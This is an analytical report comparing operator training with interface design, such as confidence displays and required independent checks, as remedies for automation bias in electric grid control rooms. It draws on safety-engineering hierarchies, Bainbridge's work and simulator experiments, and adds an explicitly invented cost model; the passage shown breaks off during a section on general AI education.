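# Training versus interface design as the remedy for automation bias in control rooms

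## Automation bias in control rooms and the remedies proposed for it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Psychologists working with NASA studied it in simulated flight tasks, but it can arise wherever software gives advice and a person makes the decision, including in clinics, nuclear plants and electric grid control rooms. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) note in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that people may favour a system's suggestion "even in the face of contradictory information".

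An organisation worried about automation bias can train its operators. It can also change the tool and how it is used, for example by showing how likely an output is to be right, showing the uncertainty around a forecast, or requiring a check before anyone acts. The power grid is a useful place to compare these remedies because its operators already depend on software for calculations that nobody could do by hand in time, and trials are now introducing them to software that recommends actions.

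### What a grid control room does

A few people in a grid control room run a high-voltage network around the clock. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024), a review of control room practice from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), shows a mid-sized room with a lead operator, a second operator and a shift supervisor in front of a wall-sized diagram of the network. Automatic controls handle a small part of the work, such as adjusting generator output. People take most of the other actions, by remote command or by calling a field crew that drives to the substation and turns a crank.

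Operators must keep every line, transformer and voltage within its limits, both now and after the next failure. If a line overloads, protective relays disconnect it and its power shifts to neighbouring lines. Those may overload in turn, which is how a regional blackout can develop. If the system exceeds one of the limits that are most dangerous to breach, operators usually have 15 minutes to bring it back within that limit, if necessary by cutting off customers. North America has 180 transmission operators (the organisations that run the control rooms) and 18 reliability coordinators, which monitor whole regions and can give the transmission operators orders.

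US operators generally come from line crews, substations or naval reactors, and rarely from engineering schools. Anderson and colleagues describe them as sceptical of new technology and insistent on consistency, so gullibility alone can't explain the concern about automation bias in this trade. An experienced operator knows that switching in a capacitor raises the local voltage, but estimating by how much when the network is in an unusual state is very difficult and requires the software.

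### The tools that reach the operator

A decision-support tool is software that forecasts, diagnoses or recommends an action but leaves the final decision to a person. Grid operators use four main kinds.

The first is the forecast of demand and of wind and solar output. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages 90% of the Texas load, has added machine learning to its forecasting. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes one tool that forecasts how much charge the system's batteries hold and another that forecasts the demand of large flexible consumers. Both forecast from two hours to a week ahead by averaging the results of several models, with a separate neural network for some extreme weather conditions.

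Contingency analysis is older and is based on physics. The software takes the current state of the network, removes one line, transformer or generator, calculates where the power would flow, and repeats this for every failure on its list. In the western United States, one run can cover more than 9,000 failures. The standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) require an assessment every 30 minutes, and most utilities make one every five minutes. The method has limitations that, according to Anderson and colleagues, users often neglect or don't completely understand. It assumes that the grid passes smoothly from the old state to the new one, although the loss of a large generator can set off oscillations. It also generally treats equipment that would trip after the first failure as still in service.

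Alarm summaries address a different problem, the number of messages. Kroposki (2025) points out in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* that even regular weather can set off many alarms. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents SEA-IT, an alarm dashboard that runs an AI model on local computers. The Electric Power Research Institute's demonstration tool, aLLarMa, uses a language model to explain groups of alarms. It offers a longer explanation for novices and a shorter one, without the context, for experts (EPRI, 2026). The tool's 2026 update adds "Basic Suggested Actions", which moves it towards the fourth kind.

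That kind recommends what to do. The operator's first options are actions that cost the utility nothing, such as switching a capacitor or a line. The next is redispatch, which means paying some generators to produce more and others less, and the last resort is load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers. Operators mostly choose among these using written procedures and experience. ERCOT lists recommending emergency actions, including load shedding, as a potential use of language models.

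How much of this is in service is easy to overstate. In 2024 Anderson and colleagues found that utilities had deployed few if any machine-learning tools for contingency analysis. The reason they give is that the layout of the grid changes all the time, which makes it hard to assemble valid training data. This is a case of distribution shift, a change in conditions that makes current data unlike the data on which a model was trained. EPRI (2026) describes AI in the energy sector as moving rapidly from pilot projects to deployment, though in a press release for its own programme of risk assessment. The individual projects look more tentative:

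- Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, describe a California pilot that applies a language model to planned maintenance requests.
- PNNL will test AI aids with Amazon in its own operations centre, and acknowledges that language models produce errors.
- Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports federal funding for AI tools that support operators in real time.
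- PJM, another large US grid operator, held its first summit on applying AI to its work only in October 2026, as Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, recounts.

Machine-learned forecasts are therefore in use, while machine-learned recommendations are mostly still in trials.

A decision-support tool is opaque if its user cannot see why it gave an output or when it is likely to be wrong. Deep neural networks are the usual example, and ERCOT attributes the slow adoption of machine learning partly to the difficulty of explaining its results. But opacity depends on the user as well as the software. An engineer can trace a contingency result back to its equations, but the same result is opaque to an operator who doesn't know when the tool is likely to be wrong.

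### Errors, complacency and calibrated reliance

An operator who used to scan the voltage readings and now reads only the alarm summary shows an everyday form of automation bias, relying on the summary instead of searching for problems. This bias can lead to two kinds of error.

A commission error means acting on wrong automated advice despite available contrary evidence. For example, a tool using an old reading might recommend redispatch to relieve an overloaded line, and the operator might order it even though the live meter on the next screen shows the line at half capacity. An omission error means missing a problem because the automation did not report it. For example, the contingency list could show no problems while nobody looks at a frequency chart in the same room that shows a growing oscillation.

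Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. For example, an operator becomes complacent if they compare the solar forecast with actual output every hour in the tool's first month, but later stop doing so even as a storm front approaches. This may not lead to an error, since the forecast may turn out to be right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, reports that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It occurs in experts as well as novices, according to the review.

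All the remedies aim at calibrated reliance, which means relying on a tool more where it is likely to be right and less where it is likely to be wrong. A grid operator might accept the load forecast on an ordinary Tuesday but look for other evidence on a holiday with an ice storm. Operators can do this if they have the habit of estimating a result before looking at the tool's output. Anderson and colleagues give an example in which three parallel lines serve an area in a synthetic network. One is out of service, and the other two each carry about 70% of their limit. The operator reasons that if one more fails, the last line must carry about 140% of its limit, and then looks at the contingency analysis, which gives an overload of 34.8%. The estimate is rough but would expose an output that was badly wrong.

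In *Automation*, Skitka reports an experiment that measured both kinds of error. Eighty undergraduates flew simulated flights in which they tracked a target with a joystick, reported waypoints on a map and watched four gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong directions on another six. The experimenters had told the participants that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always accurate.

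Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it didn't flag, while those without it missed 0.18. They followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directions, and 23.1% of them followed all six. Yet they underrated the aid, guessing on average that its directions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They were students with nothing at stake, so the rates are weak evidence of how often control room operators would make these errors. But the result does suggest that a low opinion of a tool doesn't prevent such errors if people are too busy, or not inclined, to check other sources of information.

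### Why accepting correct advice is not bias

The same experiment shows why counting how often people agree with a machine does not measure automation bias. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, participants who had it gave 83.03 correct responses, compared with 71.85 for those who did not. Over all 100 events, participants with the aid still gave more correct responses, 88.67 compared with 83.68. Removing the aid would have prevented the errors it induced but led to a larger number of ordinary errors.

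Automation bias shows in how operators respond to wrong recommendations. Two operators may correctly accept the same 980 recommendations and differ only in how they handle the wrong ones. An operator who rejected every recommendation would never make a commission error but would be useless. A bad outcome does not prove bias, because if every screen in the room draws on the same faulty meter, an operator who followed the advice had no contrary evidence to ignore.

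Operators may accept correct advice whether or not they are complacent, so an experiment has to include some wrong advice, along with evidence that would reveal the error. It should also report how often operators reject correct advice, because a remedy that makes people reject all advice slightly more often will reduce commission errors without improving their judgment.

### The remedies under comparison

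In this report, a safety control is any measure that lowers a risk, whether a design feature, a procedure or training. Safety engineers conventionally rank training below design, but that ranking doesn't show which control works against automation bias.

Training can mean a warning that the tool makes mistakes, instruction in how it works, or practice on cases where it fails. Utilities have an established method for organising such work, the systematic approach to training, in which they derive the training from a list of job tasks, deliver it, test the trainee and revise the programme. Training is attractive because the tool can stay as it is. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This does not settle the comparison with interface design, because the statement summarises experiments up to 2010 and training might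 still reduce a bias it cannot prevent.

A confidence display shows how likely a particular output is to be right, for instance with a figure of 70% beside a recommended switching action. An uncertainty visualization shows the range of possible values around a forecast or estimate, such as a band around tomorrow's demand curve. One of ERCOT's potential projects comes close to a confidence display. Its model would recognise weather in which the forecast of demand minus wind and solar tends to go wrong, and give operators a risk assessment. Displays like these can only help if the stated probabilities are accurate and operators act differently when they see a low one.

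The third remedy is to require an independent check, which verifies a result using another person, method or data source that does not depend on it. A related technique, cognitive forcing, adds an interface step that makes the user think before accepting advice, such as recording a judgment before the advice appears.

A required check is partly design and partly procedure. The rule that a second operator must review a switching plan is procedure, and operators on a busy shift can skip it. The design part includes software that blocks the command until the second operator has entered a result, and the choice of what that operator sees, which determines whether the check is independent. Anderson and colleagues describe operators who, given time, test their planned actions on a saved copy of the current network model. This can reveal a badly chosen action, but it is unlikely to reveal a breaker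 that the model wrongly shows as closed, because the copy contains the same mistake. Operators also submit proposed actions to the reliability coordinator, who has a wider view of the region, but this check is independent only to the extent that the coordinator's data are independent of the operators' data.

### An invented scenario

The following scenario is invented, and its numbers come from no real control room. A tool gives 1,000 recommendations a year, of which 20 are wrong. Operators check 30% of all recommendations, and a check exposes 90% of errors. They therefore catch

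20 × 0.30 × 0.90 = 5.4

wrong recommendations a year, and 14.6 go uncaught.

The calculation assumes that operators can't tell which advice is bad when they choose what to check. Of their 300 checks, 294 fall on correct recommendations and 6 on wrong ones, so they make about 56 checks for each error they catch. Training that made every check perfect without increasing the number of checks would catch 6 errors instead of 5.4. Training that persuaded operators to check twice as often would catch 10.8, but would require another 300 checks. A confidence display could reach the same 10.8 with no extra checks if it drew operators to 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations instead of 6. A rule to check everything would catch 18 if people still found 90% of errors when 98 of every 100 recommendations they checked were correct, which I would not take for granted in any workplace.

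The scenario leaves out omission errors, because in those cases the tool gives the operator no recommendation to check. It also leaves out correct advice that operators wrongly reject and the time that checking uses up within a 15-minute limit. The remaining questions are which remedy lowers the number of uncaught errors and which one institutions choose.

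## Why safety engineers rank training below design, and how far the ranking holds

Safety engineers in factories and hospitals had to choose between training people and changing equipment long before decision-support software arrived, and they mostly came to prefer changing the equipment. Occupational health, machinery design and medicine each rank safety measures accordingly, though they sort them somewhat differently.

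### The rankings in industry and medicine

The *Hierarchy of Controls* from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) ranks five ways to protect workers from a hazard. Generally from most to least effective, they are elimination of the hazard, substitution of something safer, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. In a print shop with harmful solvent fumes, substitution could mean plant-based inks and an engineering control could be ventilation. Training is an administrative control, along with job rotation and rest breaks. NIOSH ranks the first three levels higher because they work "without significant human interaction", while the last two need continuing effort from workers and supervisors. Ventilation, for example, still protects workers who have forgotten their safety training.

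Training is still necessary under this scheme. NIOSH wants employers to train people in whatever controls they adopt. OSHA's *The Hierarchy of Controls* (2025), a worksheet from the US workplace safety regulator, notes that even an engineering control such as a local exhaust system requires training.

NIOSH also explains why employers often rely on the lower levels. Elimination and substitution are hardest to introduce once a process exists, and engineering controls can cost more at the start, even if they are cheaper to run. Similarly, a utility that has already bought an opaque forecasting tool can schedule a training course much sooner than it can get the vendor to rebuild the interface.

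The main international standard for machinery is ISO 12100, whose 2010 edition is reproduced in Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO 12100* (2012). It requires designers first to try to design the hazard out, then to fit guards and protective devices, and finally to provide information such as warning signals and a handbook. Training belongs to a separate group of measures that the standard leaves to the machine's user and does not rank against one another. The standard states that design-stage measures "usually prove more effective" than the user's. An earlier version, ISO (2003), explained that protection inherent in the machine tends to last, whereas guards can fail, people can defeat them, and people may not follow instructions.

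A blunter draft revision by ISO (2025) forbids designers to treat training, experience or ability as a substitute for practicable design measures or safeguards, and directs them to allow for the "relatively low reliability" of training when they estimate risk. The draft is not in force. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety vendor, it failed a vote at the end of 2025, and a third draft followed in August 2026. The standard covers machines that can injure people, so it doesn't govern a tool that recommends redispatch, but the EU AI Act similarly puts design first for high-risk AI systems.

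Hospitals use a ranking of corrective actions when they investigate events that harmed or nearly harmed a patient. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's guide *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* includes an "Action Hierarchy" that the US Department of Veterans Affairs developed in 2001, modeled on the NIOSH ranking. It grades actions by how much they rely on people remembering to do a task correctly. The table gives some of its examples, with grid equivalents added by analogy.

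| Grade | Hospital example | Possible grid equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Tubing that connects only the correct way | Software that refuses a command if the reading behind it is stale |
| Intermediate | Two nurses calculate a high-risk dose independently | Two operators each work out the switching plan |
| Intermediate | Simulation training with periodic refreshers | Regular simulator sessions that include wrong advice |
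| Intermediate | Computer alerts for drug interactions | A flag on a recommendation with low confidence |
| Weaker | One person calculates a dose and another reviews it | A second operator reviews the switching plan |
| Weaker | Caution labels and audible alarms | A permanent notice that the forecast may be wrong |
| Weaker | A demonstration of hard-to-use equipment | A classroom session on the tool's limits |

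The hierarchy grades some forms of training as high as some design changes, or higher. An ordinary double check gets the same low grade as a classroom session, and simulation training ranks above both. Two independent calculations rank above one calculation that a colleague reviews, which fits the idea that a check loses value when the checker starts from the first person's answer. Anyone who cites this hierarchy to show that changing the work beats training people has to leave out the double check, which is one of the most common changes.

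Confidence displays are hard to classify. They resemble both the drug alerts in the intermediate grade and the warnings in the weaker grade. Under ISO 12100 they would probably count as information for use, the last of the designer's steps. They are hardly engineering controls in NIOSH's sense either, because they have no effect until an operator reads them.

### The argument against relying on training

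The case for ranking training low depends on a few claims about people who work with equipment that usually behaves.

One reason safety engineers rank training below design is that an operator has to remember the training at every decision it applies to, while a guard stays in place. If a well-trained operator has a 95% chance of properly checking each wrong recommendation, the chance that they check all of the next 20 is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. This is a good reason to prefer software that blocks dangerous commands, but a much weaker reason to prefer a confidence display, which the operator also has to notice and use every time.

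The effects of training also fade. IHI mentions staff turnover and the tendency of an organisation to forget even a high-profile event. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) writes that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they learn about a process by applying what they know and seeing whether it worked. A good tool gives wrong advice too rarely for crews to get that practice. If a tool makes 20 errors a year and five crews share the shifts equally, each crew meets about four, and may never find out that some of them were errors. Refresher sessions can slow the forgetting. But a display can deteriorate as well. If its designers calibrated it on last year's network, changes in the network since then (distribution shift) can make its percentages wrong while the screen looks the same.

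Habit also works against training. Bainbridge argues that operators will not monitor automation effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If 2% of a tool's recommendations are wrong, an average of 98 in every 100 checks will find no error, and an operator has about a 13% chance of seeing 100 correct recommendations in a row. A half-day course has to counteract that experience for the rest of the year. A utility could insert false recommendations to keep operators alert, but Bainbridge warns that they will not trust a system whose failure rate has been artificially increased.

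Training also can't add minutes to a 15-minute limit, and the check may be the first thing an operator with a heavy workload drops. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer aid because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. But she also quotes Sinaiko's observation that people let the computer do most of the work when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy, so a heavy workload doesn't always make people defer to the machine. Practice may also make the check faster, in which case training does help with the shortage of time.

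These claims mostly concern people who already know that they should check. A course can teach an operator about the limitations of contingency analysis, but an operator who knows about them and forgets on a busy evening needs something else. The students in Skitka's experiment followed the aid's wrong directions even though they underrated it, so more information about its error rate would probably have changed little.

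### What a check is worth

Operators are sometimes right to skip a check, and a simple calculation shows when. Let p be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, d the chance that a check exposes the error if there is one, L the loss from acting on wrong advice, and c the loss from checking, including from other work the operator puts off.

An operator who accepts the recommendation unchecked faces an expected loss of p × L. One who checks it faces p × (1 − d) × L, for the errors that the check misses, plus c. Checking therefore pays when

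p × d × L > c.

The formula assumes that finding an error avoids the whole loss and that a check never leads the operator to reject good advice. It provides a benchmark for how much checking the tool's reliability and the stakes warrant, though operators don't calculate it in practice. The definition of complacency doesn't specify that amount.

Take the invented tool again, with its 20 wrong recommendations in 1,000 a year and checks that expose 90% of errors. Suppose that acting on a wrong recommendation costs 20,000 dollars in needless redispatch, and that a check costs 450 dollars in delay and neglected work. The average check is then worth

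0.02 × 0.90 × 20,000 = 360 dollars,

which is less than it costs. An operator who has no way to tell good recommendations from bad, and who checks none of them, is not complacent. Checking would start to pay at an error rate of 2.5%, which is c divided by d × L.

Training can change the operator's estimate of p. If the operator believes that 1% of the recommendations are wrong, honest training will correct that to 2%, but checking still won't pay. Training can also raise d, but even a perfect check would be worth only 400 dollars, which is less than it costs. The trainer could get this operator to check only by convincing them that the tool is worse than it is. The operator would then have reason to check everything, at a cost of 450,000 dollars to avoid losses of 360,000.

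A confidence display gives each recommendation its own probability of error, p. Suppose it marks 100 of the 1,000 recommendations as doubtful, and these include 12 of the 20 errors. For the marked recommendations, p is 12% and a check is worth 2,160 dollars. For the other 900, p is about 0.9% and a check is worth 160 dollars, so the operator can reasonably skip checking those.

Better access to evidence lowers c, the cost of a check. If designers put the live meter reading beside the recommendation, so that a check costs 150 dollars instead of 450, checking every recommendation becomes worthwhile.

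| Policy | Checks a year | Errors caught | Net gain a year (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check everything at 450 dollars each | 1,000 | 18 | −90,000 |
| Check the 100 doubtful cases at 450 dollars each | 100 | 10.8 | 171,000 |
| Check everything at 150 dollars each | 1,000 | 18 | 210,000 |

With the cheaper check, the display adds nothing to this calculation, because even a recommendation it marks as safe is narrowly worth checking (160 dollars against 150). Designers might sometimes do better to put the evidence on the same screen than to work on estimating confidence.

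The case for training would be stronger with other numbers. If a wrong recommendation could lead to load shedding that costs 2 million dollars, the average check would be worth 36,000 dollars, and a course that persuaded a reluctant operator to make it would quickly pay for itself. Training can also give operators some of the information a display would provide. An operator who has learned that the load forecast tends to fail on holidays and in ice storms can roughly estimate p case by case. Opacity limits this, since nobody can teach the conditions in which a tool fails until somebody has discovered them.

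The formula also suggests when to require a check instead of leaving it to judgment. The operator bears most of c, as effort and delay, while customers bear much of L. An operator may therefore skip a check that would benefit the network as a whole, even if their estimate of p is accurate. A rule can correct for this, but people bypass measures that take too much time or effort. In its draft, ISO tells designers to expect operators to take the "path of least resistance", and to consider whether a safety measure slows the work or is hard to use, because either gives people a reason to bypass it. Lowering c first therefore makes a required check work better.

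The model fits omission errors poorly. For these errors, p is the chance that something is wrong when the tool reports nothing, and an operator can't check every minute that passes without an alert. A display attached to recommendations won't help when the tool makes no recommendation, but a habit of scanning the frequency chart might.

### Bainbridge's case for more training

Much of the argument against relying on training comes from Bainbridge, yet she concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, "may need the greatest investment in human operator training".

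Bainbridge argues that designers automate whatever can be automated and leave the rest to the operator, including abnormal situations. If someone has to take over, something has probably gone wrong already and the process needs unusual actions, so the operator should be more skilled than average and less busy. But automation has removed the daily practice that maintained the operator's skill, along with their current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

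She also worried about the next generation of operators. The people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had often run them by hand and still relied on those skills, which their successors could not be expected to have. Grid operators face a version of this problem. They can estimate a line's loading before looking at the tool only if they have made such estimates often enough, and a tool that always shows the answer first takes away the chance to practise.

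The training she had in mind is demanding. She thought that people taught theory in a classroom, without practical exercises, would understand and remember little of it. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, time on a simulator. Because no one can simulate a fault that no one has thought of, she wanted training to cover general problem-solving strategies more than responses to particular faults.

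None of this puts training above design. Where a computer makes decisions because human judgment isn't good enough, Bainbridge calls the job of checking those decisions "an impossible task", and it is hard to see how training could make it possible. Several of her remedies are for designers. If people have to follow the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should make those decisions by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even when that is technically less efficient. Automatic systems should also fail obviously. She also had doubts about displays. A display that is ideal for normal conditions can hide an abnormal one as it develops, and a display so clear that the operator doesn't have to think may leave the operator knowing less about the process.

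The skills she wanted to preserve largely determine d in the formula. A display can flag a recommendation as doubtful, but the operator still has to work out whether it is wrong. Suppose that after years without practice, operators' checks expose only 20% of errors instead of 90%. The value of checking a doubtful recommendation then falls from 2,160 dollars to 480, barely more than the check's cost of 450. The display's net gain falls from 171,000 dollars a year to 3,000. On these invented figures, almost all the display's benefit depends on operators' skill at finding errors, which the display doesn't provide.

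Bainbridge argued from reasoning and small studies of process plants and cockpits. She marked some of her argument as speculation, including her worry about very clear displays, and she did not compare trained operators with redesigned tools. But I think she showed that an organisation can't treat better automation as a reason to spend less on operators' skills.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her argument beyond automation to training, procedures and design. It argues that specialists tend to use all four to control the variability of human performance, although few of these measures would work without that variability. For instance, when two lines are out for maintenance, a written procedure for relieving an overload may work only because the operator adapts it. This is an objection to ranking controls purely by how little they depend on people. If operators always follow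 the tool, the control room depends very little on their judgment but has no defence when the tool is wrong.

### How good the evidence behind the hierarchy is

Some evidence supports the hierarchy of controls. Dyreborg and colleagues (2022), in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, reviewed 100 studies covering 120 cases of safety interventions. Sixteen were randomised trials, 30 compared groups before and after a change, and 54 used repeated measurements over time. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches did, and the overall pattern agreed with the hierarchy. Combinations of measures had moderate to strong effects, especially when they included engineering controls. Efforts to improve the safety climate, such as feedback or leadership training, had more modest effects over short follow-up periods.

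A Cochrane review of construction injuries, covering studies published up to April 2017, is broadly consistent with this ranking. It concludes that regional training and safety campaigns may not reduce non-fatal injuries, while subsidies for replacing scaffolding may. A campaign with several components inside a single company may also work, so the review doesn't support a simple rule that changing equipment works and changing people's behavior doesn't.

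*Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), a RAND Europe study for Lloyd's Register Foundation, examined 53 reviews published from 2015 onward and found sparse, varied evidence and many poor primary studies. Some studies measured what workers knew about safety but not injuries, which could easily make training look more effective than it is, since a course can raise test scores without changing what anyone does. Twelve of the reviews dealt with education and training and only four with technology and engineering. The study did not test the hierarchy itself, so its findings don't contradict Dyreborg and colleagues, but the weak evidence makes it hard to estimate reliably how much better engineering controls are.

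The larger difficulty in applying these studies to control rooms is that they counted accidents and injuries in settings where an engineering control is typically something like a machine guard, which works whether or not anyone is paying attention. Dyreborg and colleagues also set out to compare interventions with no intervention or usual practice, so the comparison between types of control is largely indirect. These results support using software that blocks a command, but they provide very little evidence about whether showing a confidence percentage beside a recommendation works better than an afternoon of simulator training with a tool that gives bad advice.

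IHI's position on training transfers more easily to control rooms. IHI considers training and policy changes often necessary to establish proficiency but unlikely to produce lasting improvement when hospitals use them alone, and it asks every review team to recommend at least one action from a higher grade. Confidence displays show why training can be necessary. Grid operators read percentages all day as line loadings, and one who sees "70%" beside a switching action could mistake it for a loading unless someone has explained that it is the chance the recommendation is right.

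The controls that most deserve the top ranking act before the operator has to judge anything. If the software withholds a redispatch recommendation whenever the meter reading behind it is more than five minutes old, even a tired operator with no training can't follow that bad advice. But the same operator might take the empty panel to mean that no line is overloaded, and so make an omission error instead. NIOSH similarly warns that substituting a safer alternative can bring new risks. The designers could replace the empty panel with a message that the data are too old, but operators would still need to learn where to look when they see it.

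## Experiments on training people not to over-rely on automation

A utility that wants its operators to rely less on a tool can warn them about automation bias, let them practise with a tool that fails, or teach them about AI in general. In simulator experiments, mostly with students, psychologists have found that warnings and practice each reduce some errors but leave others as common as before. The evidence on teaching people about AI in general is weaker, because it comes from comparing two groups who differed in many other ways.

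### Warning people about the bias

Skitka tested warnings with the same simulated flight task she had used to compare students with and without an automated aid. This time all 144 students had the aid and worked either alone or in pairs. Over four flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directions. As before, Skitka told everyone that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

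Before starting, each of the three groups also received different instructions. Skitka told the first group only that they could check the aid's directions against the gauges and the map, and told the second that they must check every direction. The third group received the same order as the second, with an explanation of automation bias and of omission and commission errors. Skitka also told this group how to avoid both errors by watching the instruments without waiting for a prompt and by verifying the aid's output. Everyone then practised for five minutes.

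| Instructions | Wrong directions followed, out of six | Share followed |
|---|---|---|
| They could check | 3.84 | 64% |
| They must check | 3.31 | 55% |
| They must check, with an explanation of the bias | 2.59 | 43% |

The group that heard the explanation made about a third fewer commission errors than the group with the usual instructions, a large gain from a change in the briefing. But these students still followed more than 40% of the wrong directions, soon after hearing how people make this mistake.

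The instructions made no significant difference to omission errors, and students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), a journal article that appears to describe the same experiment, also reports that the training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" next to each direction reduced either kind of error.

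The statistics leave some doubt about whether the explanation did better than the plain order to check. Skitka reports an F ratio, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, of 12.80. But the averages and standard deviations in her report imply a ratio of only about 3.8, if each group had a third of the 96 pairs and individuals. A ratio of 3.8 would still be statistically significant at the 5% level. The gap between the explanation and the usual instructions would also be significant, so it is reasonably clear that the order and the explanation together reduced commission errors. The gap between the explanation and the order to check would not be significant, so it is less clear that the explanation was the part that mattered.

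The difference between the two kinds of error makes sense if the main obstacle is attention. A wrong direction appears on the screen, which can remind the student of the warning. An unannounced event gives no such reminder, so the student has to keep scanning the gauges while steering with a joystick. Telling students that they might miss something doesn't give them more attention to spare. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* similarly traces both complacency and automation bias largely to how people divide their attention. A grid operator who has learned about omission errors would face the same difficulty with three field crews on the phone.

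Skitka gives no figures for how often the students in this experiment rejected correct directions, so the fall in commission errors could reflect better judgment or a general reluctance to follow the aid. A small increase in reluctance would cancel the benefit. The explanation prevented an average of 1.25 errors per crew or individual. If the aid had given 88 correct directions, as in her earlier experiment, wrongly rejecting another 1.4% of them would have added as many errors as the explanation prevented.

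*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. The experiment is consistent with that conclusion, but a measure that removed a third of operators' commission errors would still be useful to a utility.

### Practising with a tool that fails

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, directly compared telling people that a tool fails with letting them see it fail. The task was much closer to control room work than the flight simulation was.

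The participants were 24 engineering students, one of whom was later excluded for not following the procedure. The students supervised a simulated life support system for a spacecraft, in which automatic controls kept the oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure within range. When a part such as a valve or sensor broke, an aid normally raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the steps for dealing with it. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking to see tank levels, flow rates and a graph of the past four minutes. Each reading disappeared after ten seconds, so checking took some effort. The students also had to record a reading every minute and respond quickly to a symbol that appeared at unpredictable times.

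All the students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults without the aid. On another day they learned to use it, and Bahner and colleagues warned them all that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid then worked perfectly through ten practice faults for half the students, but failed to detect two of the ten for the other half. The experimenters told this second group which faults they had found, to make sure they noticed the aid's failures.

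The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| Measure | Warned only | Warned and practised with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings requested per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.43 | 19.06 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18.2% |
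| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Relevant readings checked before a repair | About 60% | About 60% |
| Made the wrong repair after the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The last two rows give averages for all the students, because the groups hardly differed.

Practice with faults the automation missed greatly reduced omission errors at the first miss, which the warning in Skitka's experiment had not done. But the samples are tiny. The percentages for the first miss correspond to 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size is very uncertain. It is also unclear how the practice worked. The practised group looked at more readings, but students who detected the first miss had not looked at significantly more than students who overlooked it.

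By the second miss, the students who had only been warned did almost as well as those who had practised. The practised group's error rate had stayed the same, so the warned group had caught up, presumably because they learned from the first miss what the others had learned from practice. Practice therefore spared people from having to learn through a failure on the job. That may matter a lot in a control room, where the first failure might be an overload that nobody notices.

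When the aid gave a false diagnosis, about three quarters of the students made the repair it recommended, and practice with missed faults did not reduce this proportion. Students who had this practice had learned that the aid could fail to raise an alarm, but they apparently didn't conclude that its diagnoses might be wrong too.

In an earlier experiment described by Bahner and colleagues, training also helped with only one kind of failure, but it was the other kind. Students who met false diagnoses during practice later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only received a warning. But they didn't look at more readings when the aid displayed no fault. So training has to include both kinds of failure to reduce both kinds of error. For a grid tool, that would mean some exercises in which it recommends the wrong redispatch and others in which it reports no problem while an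 oscillation grows.

People also need to know how to interpret the evidence they check. Students who caught the false diagnosis had checked an average of 89% of the relevant readings during the nine faults that the aid diagnosed correctly. Those who followed it had checked 49%, which suggests that thorough checking helped. Yet a fifth of those who followed the false diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. More checking would not have helped them, because their problem was interpreting the readings. In terms of the earlier formula, they had made the effort to check (c), but their chance of exposing an error by checking (d) was low.

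Experiencing a failure seems to affect people more than a long period of reliable operation. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a similar aid before it failed, and whether this was their first or second failure. The failures had the stronger effects. This is encouraging for trainers, because they can stage a failure in an afternoon but have little control over the months of correct recommendations that follow.

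Extra time with a tool is a poor substitute for practice that includes its failures. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, people cannot overcome complacency with simple practice. Another 20 hours with a tool that is always right would probably only strengthen the habit of not checking. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, the practice that worked included failures, and the experimenters made sure people noticed them.

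### Teaching people about AI in general

Both of these approaches prepare people for errors in a particular tool. A broader course would teach how AI systems work, what they do well and how they tend to fail, in the hope that people will then judge any tool better. Utilities might find this attractive because they can buy one course for the whole company.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, provide some indirect evidence. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The academy teaches all its cadets about AI and working with it. To make the groups similar, the researchers included only members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

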